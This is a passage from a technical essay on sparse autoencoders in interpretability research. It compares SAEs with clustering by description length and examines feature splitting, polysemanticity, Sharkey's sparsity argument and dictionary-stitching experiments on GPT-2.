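Suppose a researcher wants to send a large set of activations to a colleague who will accept a small error. With an SAE, the sender runs the encoder on every activation and sends the resulting code, which states the active features and their strengths. The sender also sends the decoder, once, so that the colleague can turn each code back into an approximate activation. The description length (DL) is the sum of the two parts:

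DL = bits for the codes + bits for the decoder

The two researchers must agree beforehand on a tolerance, which can be a limit on the reconstruction error or on the damage to the network's predictions when reconstructions replace the real activations. The best SAE is the one with the smallest description length within that tolerance. Without a tolerance, an SAE that never activates any feature would count as best, since its codes are empty.

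The codes take more bits as the dataset grows, but the decoder's size is fixed, so Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the decoder out for large datasets. For GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, the decoder of an SAE with 25,000 features contains 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers, or about 134 million bits at 7 bits each. Spread across a billion tokens, that adds 0.13 bits per token, but across 10,000 tokens it adds more than 13,000 bits per token, which is more than sending the activations themselves would take.

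For the codes, the paper gives an upper bound on the number of bits per activation:

DL ≤ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Here L0 is the number of active features, D is the size of the dictionary and B is the number of bits for each active feature's strength. Picking one feature out of D takes log₂ D bits, and the sender does this L0 times. The true number of bits is lower than this bound because the bound includes bits for the order of the active features, which the decoder doesn't need. A good code could also save bits by giving shorter codewords to more common features.

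### Three codes for GPT-2

Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three ways of sending activations from GPT-2. The first row of the table describes an SAE that Joseph Bloom released for layer 8. The last row describes a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

| Code | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L0 = 65 and D = 25,000 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
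| Raw activations | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One entry for every possible text | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |

About 950 of the SAE's 1,405 bits identify the active features, and the other 455 encode their strengths. Without the bits that encode the order in which the features are listed, identifying them takes about 650 bits and the whole code takes about 1,100.

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row. That is 7 × 1,999, so the calculation appears to multiply two terms that the bound adds. The SAE has the shortest code with either figure, but with the corrected one, the one-entry code is shorter than the code for the raw activations instead of being the longest.

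The one-entry code is an extreme form of clustering, with a separate group for every activation. It takes 1,999 bits if the dictionary covers every possible text, nearly all of which are nonsense. A dictionary for a real dataset needs entries only for the activations in it, and picking one out of a billion takes about 30 bits, far fewer than the SAE's code. But this dictionary is a copy of the whole dataset, which adds 5,376 bits per token. The decoder grows with the data in this case, so its size has to be included in the total.

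### Holding the error equal

A more ordinary clustering, with 25,000 centroids, needs only log₂ 25,000 = 14.6 bits per token. Its dictionary is the same size as the SAE's, and its code is about a hundredth as long. But one centroid is usually a much cruder approximation than a sum of 65 features, so the two codes don't reproduce the activations equally well. The three codes for GPT-2 also differ in accuracy. The SAE explains 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two codes lose only rounding precision, and Ayonrinde and colleagues concede that this makes the comparison slightly unfair.

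Clustering could reduce its error by using more centroids, but it would need a great many. If activations vary in r independent directions, halving the typical distance to the nearest centroid takes about 2^r times as many centroids. With r = 20, the number needed rises from 25,000 to about 26 billion. Specifying one centroid would still take only about 35 bits, but nobody could inspect them all.

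An SAE can never beat clustering on code length alone. If strengths are rounded to 7 bits, an SAE with 65 active features can produce only a finite number of reconstructions. We could make each reconstruction a centroid and label it with the SAE's own code. This clustering would have the same error and code length as the SAE, but its dictionary would have roughly 2^1,100 entries. Any saving in bits from factorisation must therefore come from the dictionary, as it did with the 30 components and 1,000 centroids for coloured shapes. A calculation that leaves out the decoder excludes this saving, because the dictionary takes up most of the bits in clustering.

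Clustering can also reduce its error by storing more than a centroid for each group. *SplInterp* (2025) reports an experiment with 100 points in a plane, drawn from three clusters. The SAE had a lower error than k-means, but a higher one than k-means with one local direction per cluster.

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Its mixture models have between 1,000 and 32,000 clusters, and each cluster has ten local directions. Picking one of 32,000 clusters takes 15 bits, and ten local coordinates at 7 bits each would bring the code to 85 bits, far below the 1,405 for the GPT-2 SAE. But the shorter code would favour the mixture model only if both methods left the same error.

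One way to make such comparisons fair is to include the bits needed to correct the error. The sender transmits the code and then enough of the residual, the difference between the original and the reconstruction, to bring every method to the same accuracy. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) does this for an image model. For normally distributed values with variance v, reducing the squared error to δ takes ½ log₂(v/δ) bits per direction.

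For example, suppose activations vary equally in 100 independent directions, and the colleague will accept an error of 7% of the variance. Sending each activation without a dictionary takes 100 × ½ log₂(1/0.07), or about 192 bits. Now suppose 25,000 clusters explain half of the variance in every direction. The group number takes 14.6 bits and the correction takes about 142, so each activation takes about 156 bits. That is fewer than the 192 bits needed without a dictionary, but more than ten times as many as the group number alone.

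Even a comparison at equal error can mislead if the error measure is poor. In some language models, a single direction accounts for nearly all the variance in the activations, so an SAE can score very well by reconstructing that direction alone. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B that explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. A k-means clustering might also capture that direction and get a similar overall score, although the two methods could differ greatly in how much of the remaining variance they explain.

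Measuring the effect on the network's predictions avoids this problem, but the result depends on the baseline. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4. On a scale where setting the activations to zero, which ruins the predictions, scores 0% and the original activations score 100%, the SAE scores 98.2%. Yet when the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations, GPT-4 predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A 2% tolerance on the first scale would therefore allow a very large loss of information.

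### Fragments, strokes and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs at equal error on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with different dictionary sizes and values of L0, and kept those with a mean squared error of about 0.0150 on test images. Rounding the strengths to roughly 5 bits changed the error by only about 0.0001.

Instead of using the upper bound, they calculated the entropy of each feature's rounded strengths, which is the average number of bits an ideal code needs for that feature. A feature that is simply on or off, and is on with probability p, has the entropy

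H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A feature's entropy is 1 bit when p = 0.5, but only 0.47 bits when p = 0.1 and 0.08 bits when p = 0.01, because a rare feature is nearly always off and the colleague can expect that. The description length of the code is the sum of the features' entropies.

The SAE that gave the shortest description had a dictionary size and L0 between two extremes. SAEs with small dictionaries and a high L0 had features that looked like small fragments of digits, or like the diffuse patterns that PCA produces. Their codes were long because they included many feature strengths. SAEs with very large dictionaries and a low L0 had features that looked like whole digits from the dataset. Their codes included few strengths, but identifying the active features took many bits. SAEs between these extremes had features that looked like pen strokes that could belong to several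 digits.

The whole-digit SAEs resemble clustering, since each feature is close to a stored example. In this experiment, then, reusable parts gave a shorter description than stored examples at the same error. Including the decoder, which the calculation left out, would have made the large dictionaries look even worse. This doesn't contradict the argument about listing every reconstruction as a centroid, because these SAEs coded each feature separately, whereas a clustering would send a single group number.

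The experiment is small, however. It used images rather than network activations, it didn't include k-means, and the researchers judged the features by eye. The result also depends on the tolerance. If the colleague would accept a very blurry digit, ten average digits might be enough, and choosing one takes only 3.3 bits. A stricter tolerance favours parts that can combine to show differences in handwriting.

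### When a combination deserves its own feature

SAEs with larger dictionaries often replace one feature with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. The sparsity penalty can encourage splitting even when the narrower features add nothing to the explanation. Ayonrinde and colleagues use a simple model to show when counting bits would discourage splitting.

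Suppose each input may have property A, property B, both or neither. One dictionary has two features, A and B, and represents an input with both properties as their sum. A second dictionary has three features that are never active together: "A without B", "B without A" and "A and B". Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly. The second is in effect a clustering into four groups, where the fourth group contains the inputs with neither property.

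The larger dictionary always has a lower L0, because an input with both properties activates one feature instead of two. Its description length may be higher or lower, depending on how often A and B occur together. In the following table, each property has a probability of 0.1.

| Probability of both | Two features: L0 | Two features: bits | Three features: L0 | Three features: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
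| 0.01 (independent) | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 0.09 (strongly correlated) | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.11 | 0.598 |

Separate features for A and B take 2 × H(0.1) = 0.938 bits however often the two properties occur together, since each is active on a tenth of the inputs. The alternative is three features, "A without B", "B without A" and "A and B". If A and B are independent, the first two each have a probability of 0.09, and the three features take 2 × H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954 bits. If A and B nearly always occur together, the total falls to 2 × H(0.01) + H(0.09) = 0.598 bits. The two dictionaries take the same number of bits when the probability of both properties is about 0.025, two and a half times the chance rate. Splitting saves bits only when they occur together more often than that.

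This difference arises because each feature is coded separately. The two dictionaries carry the same information, so coding all the features together would take the same number of bits for both, 0.938 in the independent case and 0.595 in the correlated one. With separate codes, the three-feature dictionary uses unnecessary bits to record that "B without A" is off when "A without B" is on. The two-feature dictionary uses unnecessary bits in the correlated case because the code for B doesn't take into account that A makes B very likely.

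Ayonrinde and colleagues code features separately because independent additivity requires that a reader can understand each feature without the others. K-means doesn't waste bits on separate coding, since its group number is already a joint code. It would take 0.938 or 0.595 bits here and would never take more bits than either set of features. Clustering becomes inefficient only when many properties combine and the number of groups grows very large.

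### Animals and birds

Some features imply others. Every bird is an animal, so a "bird" feature should be active only when an "animal" feature is. The sparsity penalty doesn't favour this, because a bird would activate two features. An ordinary SAE would do better to learn "bird" and "animal other than a bird", which are never active together. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that a hierarchical code is shorter. The sender states whether an animal is present and, only if there is one, whether it is a bird.

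Suppose 20% of inputs contain an animal and 5% contain a bird, so a quarter of the animals are birds. The separate features cost H(0.15) + H(0.05) = 0.896 bits. The hierarchical code costs H(0.2) + 0.2 × H(0.25) = 0.884 bits, because the question about birds comes up on only a fifth of the inputs. L0 rises from 0.20 to 0.25. (The paper's formula would give 0.45, apparently because it adds the probability that an animal is a bird instead of the probability of a bird.)

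The hierarchical code is always at least as short, but in this example it saves just over 1%. Its greater benefit may be that the dictionary contains "animal" as a concept instead of the awkward "animal other than a bird". The saving requires a decoder that uses the hierarchy. If an ordinary SAE learned overlapping features for "animal" and "bird" and coded them separately, the description would take H(0.2) + H(0.05) = 1.008 bits, more than either alternative.

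*Tree SAE* (2026) trains hierarchical SAEs with two or four levels of features on the activations of a language model. In one comparison with another hierarchical design, both have the same total number of active features (L0): 8 with a dictionary of about 6,000 features and 64 with one of about 49,000. Matching L0 does not match the number of bits. If the receiver already knows the active parents, the code for a child only has to pick it out from those parents' children, so two SAEs with 64 active features can have codes of quite different lengths.

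### The number of features

Description length might also help researchers choose the size of the dictionary. Bricken and five colleagues proposed this in "Features as the Simplest Factorization", a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. Researchers had no good definition of a feature and no reliable way to tell whether a dictionary was too small to contain every feature or so large that it split some of them. They suggested defining features as the simplest factorisation of the activations, which would solve both problems.

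The researchers measured how simple a factorisation is by counting the bits in its two tables, the codes and the dictionary. They sorted the entries of each table into a histogram with 100 bins, calculated how many bits each entry needs given how common its bin is, and added these up. A larger dictionary usually takes more bits, but it makes the codes sparser, so they take fewer.

The researchers tested the idea on artificial data, made by randomly projecting sparse vectors into 32 dimensions. They ran dictionary learning with different dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties, and plotted the error against the total bits. The best trade-offs between the two occurred when the dictionary had exactly as many entries as there were true components. With larger dictionaries, the curve turned back, which the researchers call a "bounce". Dictionaries of the right size also matched the true components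 most closely.

Anthropic asked readers to treat these notes like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. Bricken and his colleagues wrote that a similar bounce in real data, with the description length first falling and then rising as the dictionary grows, would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to find. Ayonrinde and colleagues report such a bounce for MNIST.

But the MNIST result is much weaker evidence. If one part of the description takes more bits as the dictionary grows and another takes fewer, the total will often have a minimum somewhere, whether or not the data have true components. The minimum was informative on artificial data because the researchers knew the true number of components and the minimum matched it. Nobody knows how many components handwritten digits have, or whether there is a true number. Language models are harder still, because some of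 their features may be far more common than others, and the best dictionary size would then depend on the amount of text and the tolerance.

### Blocks of directions

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues applied a fuller version of the method to DINOv3, an image model, to find out whether single directions are the right components. A concept such as the orientation of a curve can vary continuously, and an SAE tends to cover it with many features, each for a narrow range of angles. Their alternative is a block, a group of directions that switch on together and can take any combination of strengths. An ordinary SAE is the special case in which every block has one direction.

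The researchers set the tolerance by rounding the model's activations more and more coarsely until its performance suffered. Classifying images and dividing them into regions worked almost as well when the rounded activations kept only about 80% of the variance. Estimating depth required about 90%. They used an error of 20% for their main comparison and also checked smaller errors. The tolerance therefore reflects how much error these tasks can withstand, although a different task could require a different tolerance.

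Their description length has four terms:

DL = log₂ C(G, k) + strengths + residual + dictionary / N

The first term is the number of bits needed to identify the active blocks. C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks out of G, so the formula doesn't count bits for their order. The second and third terms count the bits for the strengths within each block and for the correction needed to reach the tolerance. The last term divides the bits needed to store the dictionary among the N activations that use it. Reconstructing badly adds bits to the correction, and storing too many entries adds bits to the dictionary, so neither gives a method a misleadingly low total.

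Grouping directions into blocks saves bits mainly in identifying which directions are active. With 8,192 blocks of three directions each, identifying 16 active blocks takes about 164 bits. An SAE with the same 24,576 directions and 48 of them active needs about 497 bits, because each active direction must be identified separately. However, larger blocks require sending more strengths, including some that may be of little use.

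The researchers trained 288 models, using three designs and varying the block size, dictionary size and number of active blocks. In the design used for the main comparison, blocks of more than one direction always gave a shorter description than the SAE, and blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest. In another design, the best block size ranged from one direction to three. Even with 16 directions available per block, the average block effectively used only about three.

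This is the most careful of these comparisons, but it tests SAEs against a richer kind of factorisation and leaves out k-means. The same formula would apply to k-means, with k = 1, no strengths to send and probably a large residual.

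## Do fewer bits mean a shorter explanation in words?

Sharkey's conclusion is about the number of words in an explanation, but the calculations so far count bits. He needed an argument that a code with few active features also has a short explanation, but acknowledged in *Sparsify* that he had no formal one. He justified the link by saying that sparsity appeared to work and by making what he called "a vague assumption" that the data contain sparse features. He wanted others to examine this assumption because that might lead to a better criterion than sparsity or a better method than SAEs.

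The assumption is that each input contains only a few concepts out of a very large number. If so, a code whose features each stand for one concept will be sparse. But Sharkey's argument depends on the converse, that the features of a sparse code will each stand for one concept, and this doesn't follow.

### Short codes with long explanations

The length of a code in bits doesn't depend on whether anyone can explain it. Suppose we give a three-digit number to each of the 1,000 objects, which come in 10 colours, 10 shapes and 10 sizes. If the digits stand for colour, shape and size, 30 one-word labels explain every number. If we assign the numbers at random, each still takes about 10 bits, but a single digit no longer means anything. The shortest explanation is then probably a list of all 1,000 objects, which takes 3,000 words at three words per object.

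Including the dictionary in the count would add more bits to the random numbering, because the decoder would have to store 1,000 vectors instead of 30. But even then, the description with fewer bits can take more words to explain. If properties A and B nearly always occur together in a large dataset, replacing "A" and "B" with "A without B", "B without A" and "A and B" saves bits, but the three labels mention properties six times instead of twice.

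The number of words also depends on what the reader already knows. "Dog" is a short label because people know what dogs are, but a feature for something without a name might need a paragraph. Ayonrinde and Jaburi account for this by writing |E|_B for the number of bits needed to state an explanation E given a background theory B. We could define semantic description length this way, with B as everything a typical reader knows, but nobody can write all of that down.

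### One active feature at a time

In the comments on *Sparsify*, a reader Sharkey calls Erik doubted that SAEs shorten even the mathematical description. An SAE activates fewer features on each input, but it has more features overall and loses some accuracy. He pointed out that if a loss of accuracy is acceptable, training a smaller network would also shorten the description. He also noted that an SAE with enough features could have just one active at a time, which would make the code for each input very short but wouldn't help anyone.

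This is a realistic worry. Six months later, Ayonrinde and colleagues, including Sharkey, found that optimising only for reconstruction and sparsity favours SAEs that are "extremely wide and sparse".

Sharkey replied that the description should cover the network together with a dataset, because a network in superposition can do different computations depending on which features are active. If every input has its own feature, the description grows in proportion to the dataset. If the features are reusable parts, a new input may be a new combination of parts that the description already covers.

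Suppose each label has five words. With one feature per input, the labels take 5 million words for a million different inputs and 50 million for ten million. With 25,000 reusable features, the labels take 125,000 words in both cases, as long as the extra inputs contain no new concepts.

The reply is less convincing for bits than for words. As Erik observed, an SAE's list of active features also grows in proportion to the dataset unless it can be compressed. But only the dictionary needs labels, so a person who has learned the 25,000 labels can read the codes for another million inputs without learning any more. Sharkey didn't make this point about labels, and he stressed in the thread that he was discussing mathematical descriptions.

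His reply also doesn't rule out ordinary clustering, because k-means with 25,000 groups has a fixed number of labels too. But matching an SAE's accuracy might take far more groups, so the argument favours SAEs only if the description must be accurate and the data contain many combinations.

Erik's main rejoinder was that the argument relies on the words "parts", "active" and "compress", which nobody had defined. He considered three ways to measure a description:

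- the length of the shortest program that approximately outputs the network and the dataset, which would probably be far shorter than any SAE
- the number of parameters in a graph of linear maps
- the number of connections in a circuit that approximates the network on the dataset

He thought the circuit might give SAEs some advantage, but wasn't convinced they would beat even the original network. Sharkey said he had no good formal definition, and agreed that, as a description of the network alone, an SAE is longer than a description based on neurons.

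Sharkey and Erik were partly using different measures of simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish parsimony (the number of entities in an explanation), conciseness (its length in bits), and complexity (the length of the shortest program that generates it). Sharkey was counting objects, while Erik began with disk space and then considered programs. These measures can rank explanations differently, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the choice between them as an open question for interpretability.

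Readers also disagreed about the size of what is being described. One argued that a network plus its training data is larger than the network only by a constant factor, perhaps 20 tokens per parameter. Sharkey thought that the two sizes multiply, because each piece of data interacts with each weight. For a network with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, adding gives 21 billion entries and multiplying gives 20 billion billion. Almost any description is shorter than a list of all the interactions, so whether an SAE counts as compression depends largely on the baseline.

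Another reader proposed using formal proofs as explanations, since a proof has a definite length. Compact Proofs, a method that Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss, does this by turning an explanation into a proof that the network performs at least at a certain level. A better explanation should allow a proof that gives a stronger guarantee and takes less computation to check. This would supply the kind of definition Erik wanted, but researchers don't yet know how to get informative guarantees for much larger models, and the length of a proof isn't the length of an explanation in words.

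Sharkey continued to work on mathematical description length. In the interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (Filan, 2025), he discussed a method for minimising "mechanistic description length". The method decomposes a network's parameters instead of its activations.

A reader whom Erik calls Ryan gave the thread's only estimate of how much words might shorten an explanation. He suggested that a full explanation of a network can't be much shorter than the network itself. A 10-terabyte model might need a 10-terabyte manual, or about 10 million books as long as *Moby-Dick*. Human concepts might reduce this by a factor of 100, to 100,000 books. The factor is a guess, but even an explanation that much shorter than the network would be far too long to read. Sharkey found the size of the manual reasonable. He suggested that AI systems could do most of the work, and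 that some uses need only a tiny part of the explanation. An audit for deception, for instance, might involve explaining 0.0001% of the network.

### Sparse, accurate and polysemantic

Another reader of *Sparsify* suspected that optimising heavily for reconstruction might make features less monosemantic. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) gives a theoretical account of how this can happen. In the paper, "rate" means the average L0 and "distortion" means the mean squared reconstruction error, so the rate isn't a number of bits.

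To define polysemanticity, they assume that each activation is a sum of known concept directions, each either present or absent. They then compare every feature's direction f with every concept's direction v:

P = average over features of (1 − the largest cos²(f, v))

A feature that points exactly along one concept scores 0. If the concepts are perpendicular, a feature that mixes two of them equally scores 0.5, and one with direction (0.6, 0.8) scores 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. Two features that point exactly along the same concept both score 0, so a dictionary can be perfectly monosemantic and still contain many duplicates.

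The paper's most general theorem states that a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never lower the smallest achievable rate at a given distortion, or the smallest achievable distortion at a given rate. This is because a stricter limit leaves fewer SAEs to choose from, so the best of those left can't be better than the best before. The same argument would work for any other restriction on SAEs. Although the paper describes monosemanticity as "never a free lunch", the theorem allows for monosemanticity without any increase in rate or distortion.

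To show when the cost is above zero, Mencattini and colleagues make stronger assumptions. The concepts are perpendicular and have length 1, the SAE has no offsets, and each feature is a plain sum of one or more concepts. For monosemantic SAEs, they also assume that the encoder and decoder use the same directions, which they prove costs nothing in this setting. A monosemantic SAE that activates features only for concepts that are present then satisfies

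distortion + rate = average number of concepts per input

If inputs contain three concepts on average and the SAE represents two of them, the distortion is 1. A monosemantic SAE can therefore reduce its error only by activating more features, but a feature that combines two concepts can represent both with a single activation.

Suppose 10% of pictures show rain, 8% show an umbrella, 6% show both, and 20% show a car, and the dictionary has room for only two features. The best monosemantic choice is "rain" and "car", which misses every umbrella and gives a distortion of 0.08. If we replace "rain" with a single feature for "rain and an umbrella", the SAE misses the 4% of pictures with only rain and the 2% with only an umbrella, so the distortion falls to 0.06. The rate also falls, from 0.30 to 0.26, so the polysemantic SAE is both sparser and more accurate.

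In this comparison, the combined feature has the lower error whenever rain occurs more often with an umbrella than without one. Mencattini and colleagues point out that this condition depends on how often the concepts occur together and doesn't require a correlation. But if the concepts are independent, it holds only when umbrellas appear in more than half of all pictures. So combining rare concepts lowers the error only if they are strongly associated. Sharkey's assumption that concepts are sparse therefore supports his argument somewhat, but he would also need to assume that few concepts regularly occur together, and many concepts in language do, as do rain and umbrellas.

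These results come from a simplified setting where the concepts are perpendicular, so the theory leaves out superposition, the main reason for using SAEs. The example also depends on the dictionary having too few features for the concepts. With a third feature, the SAE could represent umbrellas separately and make no errors, though its rate would rise to 0.38. A fourth feature would allow feature splitting, which lowers the rate again.

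"Polysemantic" also has an unusual meaning here. The neuron that responds to dog noses, metal poles and boats is active when any one of them is present, so it needs several labels. The combined feature is active only when rain and an umbrella are both present, and many people would accept "umbrella in the rain" as one concept. By the same measure, a centroid for small red cubes scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, if colour, shape and size contribute equally, even though one label fits every member of the cluster. The score measures whether units match the simplest concepts, so it is more relevant to whether units can be reused as parts than to whether a person can label them.

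Mencattini and colleagues also ran experiments on artificial data. In one, they trained an SAE with three features on activations built from four concepts in a plane. Its features started out nearly monosemantic and turned towards mixtures of concepts during training, while the error fell below what a monosemantic dictionary could achieve at the same rate. In a larger experiment, 20 concepts shared six dimensions, so they could not all be perpendicular. The researchers allowed between one and eight active features and added a penalty for polysemanticity, which they could calculate because they knew the true concepts. SAEs whose features were less polysemantic had more active features or a larger error, as the theory predicts.

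Their test on real language models is less convincing. They took published SAEs for Gemma and nine scores from SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs. They found pairs in which one SAE had fewer active features or a smaller error, and was no worse on the other measure. They reasoned that the better SAE should be at least as polysemantic, so a valid score should never rate it as less polysemantic. Automated interpretability broke this rule in 89% of pairs for TopK SAEs and 99% for ReLU SAEs. For TopK SAEs, sparse probing, which tests whether a few features can detect a known concept, broke it least often, in 35% of pairs, where 50% is chance.

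But the theorem doesn't support this test. It applies to the least polysemantic SAE possible within given limits on rate and distortion, whereas these SAEs were trained without any limit on polysemanticity. One of them could easily be worse than another on rate, distortion and polysemanticity. In fact, the sparser and more accurate SAEs nearly always had labels with better interpretability scores, which the test has to treat as a sign of lower polysemanticity. Sharkey would have expected this result. It could also mean that automated scores are a poor measure of monosemanticity, as the experiments with random networks suggest.

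The theory shows that sparse, accurate codes aren't necessarily monosemantic. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing polysemanticity without raising the rate or the distortion requires different training data rather than a different SAE. This holds for optimal SAEs under their assumptions, and only if L0 and squared error must stay as low as possible. A researcher who wants short explanations could instead accept a slightly higher L0.

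### Counting words

A direct test of Sharkey's claim would count words. The simplest way is to count the labels, which is the same as counting the units in the dictionary, but this treats "red" and a thirty-word label as equal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise a similar problem with parsimony, since it's often unclear what counts as one entity, and a simple entity counts the same as a very complex one.

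Counting the words in the labels avoids this problem, but the result depends on whether we count the words in the whole dictionary or only those needed for one input. In the following table, an SAE and a clustering each have 25,000 units, and the SAE has 65 active features per token. The label lengths are invented. We use five words for a feature and fifteen for a cluster, since a cluster's label may have to mention several properties.

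| | SAE | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Words in the whole dictionary | 125,000 | 375,000 |
| Words to describe one token | 325 | 15 |

The SAE's dictionary is a third as long, but its description of a single token is more than 20 times as long. Someone trying to understand the whole layer would prefer the SAE, but someone who wants to know what happened on one token might prefer the cluster. These counts ignore accuracy. The 325 words probably give much more information about the token than the 15 do, and anyone can shorten a label by making it vaguer.

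The measure closest to Sharkey's constraints is the number of words needed to reach a given predictive accuracy. A researcher could give a language model the labels of the active units, ask it to predict what the network will do, and find how many words each method needs to reach the same score. This would need a control without labels, because a good language model can often predict another model's output from the text alone. The test should also include interventions, such as switching off a feature, because their effects are harder to predict from the text.

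Three groups of researchers have measured related quantities, but their results don't establish whether an SAE or a clustering needs fewer words for the same accuracy. Joh and Yu counted the SAE labels that reached an F1 of 0.8. This fixes the accuracy, but it counts labels rather than words, and their comparison did not include clusters. Ayonrinde and colleagues counted bits, and Mencattini and colleagues counted active features.

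### Grades for explanatory virtues

Length is only one of the qualities that make an explanation good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list others, drawn from the philosophy of science, and grade interpretability methods by how well they take each into account. They put SAEs, including those chosen by description length, in a single column. The grades include:

| Virtue | Clustering | SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Causal-mechanistic: traces the steps from cause to effect | poor | moderate |
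| Falsifiable: makes testable predictions | good | good |
| Hard to vary: can't easily be adjusted to fit contrary evidence | moderate | moderate |
| Nomological: appeals to general laws | poor | poor |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi based these grades on their own judgement, and Ayonrinde also led the work on choosing SAEs by description length. The grade for causal mechanisms matters most, because they consider this virtue necessary for any valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability. They call clustering a "primitive" form of explanation that is usually not very accurate for a complex model, but note that users can control its simplicity by choosing the number of clusters.

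They also criticise SAEs because some features help to reconstruct activations but have little effect on the network's output, so a researcher could change them without making the explanation's predictions much worse. They add that researchers enlarge the dictionary or allow more active features without a clear justification. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that using description length instead of sparsity solved unwanted feature splitting and the problem of choosing a dictionary size. That claim seems too strong, given that the main experiment used handwritten digits.

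Their definition of "hard to vary" could nevertheless help with counting words. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit increases

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

If complexity were the number of words times a chosen penalty per word, an extra word in a label would have to improve the predictions enough to outweigh its penalty. The same formula could score the labels of both an SAE and a clustering, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't use it this way.

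## Do sparse autoencoders find parts that compose?

A description in words is modular only if its parts are general enough to reuse. An SAE always represents activations as sums of features, but its dictionary could have features for "red circle", "red square" and "blue circle" but none for "red". Such a dictionary would work much like a clustering, and the usual training objective can favour it.

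### Why sparsity can favour combined features

The sparsity penalty favours one active feature over two when both options reconstruct an activation equally well. Suppose the activation for a red circle is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, "red" and "circle". Replacing them with a single "red circle" unit vector halfway between them reduces the number of active features (L0) from 2 to 1 and the sum of feature strengths from 2 to √2 (about 1.41).

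Combined features take up more of the dictionary than separate ones, so a small SAE has no room to memorise combinations. For example, three colours and three shapes need six separate features but nine combined ones. Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, uses this example to argue that a large enough SAE might memorise the combinations.

Sparsity doesn't always favour combined features. In the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay written at the research organisation Apollo Research, a co-author gives a counterexample with two sets of nine features, three of which are active in each set at a time. A dictionary of the 18 separate features has an L0 of 6. A dictionary of all 81 pairs has an L0 of 9, if each pair is active whenever both of its members are. Sparsity therefore favours combined features most when only one feature from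 each set is active at a time, as with the colour and shape of a single object.

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, using a tiny network whose true features they knew. Each input combined what we can call a color (red or blue) and a shape (circle or square). The network compressed these inputs into two dimensions. It stored red and blue as opposite directions along one axis, and circle and square as opposite directions along a perpendicular axis. The researchers then trained SAEs with four features on these activations.

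When colour and shape always had equal strengths, the SAEs mostly learned the four pairs. Of the five SAEs trained with one choice of settings, only one found any of the true features. But this is a weak test, because every activation lay exactly along one pair's direction. The researchers acknowledge that the pairs are arguably the more natural description of such data.

They also let the two strengths vary independently, and the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly. This is more surprising because combining the features no longer lowers L0. If red has strength 0.9 and circle 0.5, the SAE needs 0.99 of "red circle" and 0.28 of "red square" to reconstruct the activation. Using pairs still lowers the sum of the strengths slightly on average, from 1 to about 0.94 if both original strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. But the description in words gets worse, because it now includes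 a square that isn't there.

In a third version, three quarters of the inputs had only a colour or only a shape. By the same arithmetic, the true features had the lower penalty, 0.63 compared with 0.77 for the pairs. More SAEs found the true features, but some still learned pairs, perhaps because training got stuck in a worse solution.

The result may not carry over to larger sets. With two values in each set, there are as many pairs as true features, so representing the pairs takes no extra space. With ten values in each set, there would be 100 pairs and only 20 true features. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to find the true features once the pairs become rare enough.

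### Stitching two dictionaries together

In a language model nobody knows the true features, but researchers can compare small dictionaries with large ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether SAEs find a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken into smaller ones. Sharkey was one of the authors. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and compared them by a method they call stitching:

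1. For each feature in the larger SAE, find the most similar direction in the smaller one, measured by cosine similarity.
2. If the similarity is below 0.7, add the feature to the smaller SAE. This usually lowers the reconstruction error, which means that the smaller SAE lacked the information.
3. If the similarity is above 0.7, adding the feature would represent the same information twice. Instead, remove the similar features from the smaller SAE and put the larger SAE's versions in their place.

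Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were new by this test. Adding all of them to the SAE with 768 features reduced its error by almost 10%. One new feature responds to "make sure". The closest directions in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3, and that SAE reconstructed activations much less accurately where the feature was active.

The other 879 features were versions of features that the smaller SAE already had, and swapping them in usually lowered L0. Some came from feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues, for instance, had found that a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII in a larger SAE. After a split, the general concept may no longer have its own feature.

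Leask and colleagues also found features that resembled several features of the smaller SAE. Each seems to combine features that were separate in the smaller SAE, which splitting doesn't explain. The similarity threshold probably causes some other combinations to be missed. A feature that mixes two perpendicular directions equally has a similarity of 0.71 to each, just above the threshold. An equal mixture of three has a similarity of only 0.58 to each, so stitching could classify it as new even though all of its parts were already in the dictionary.

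### Features made of other features

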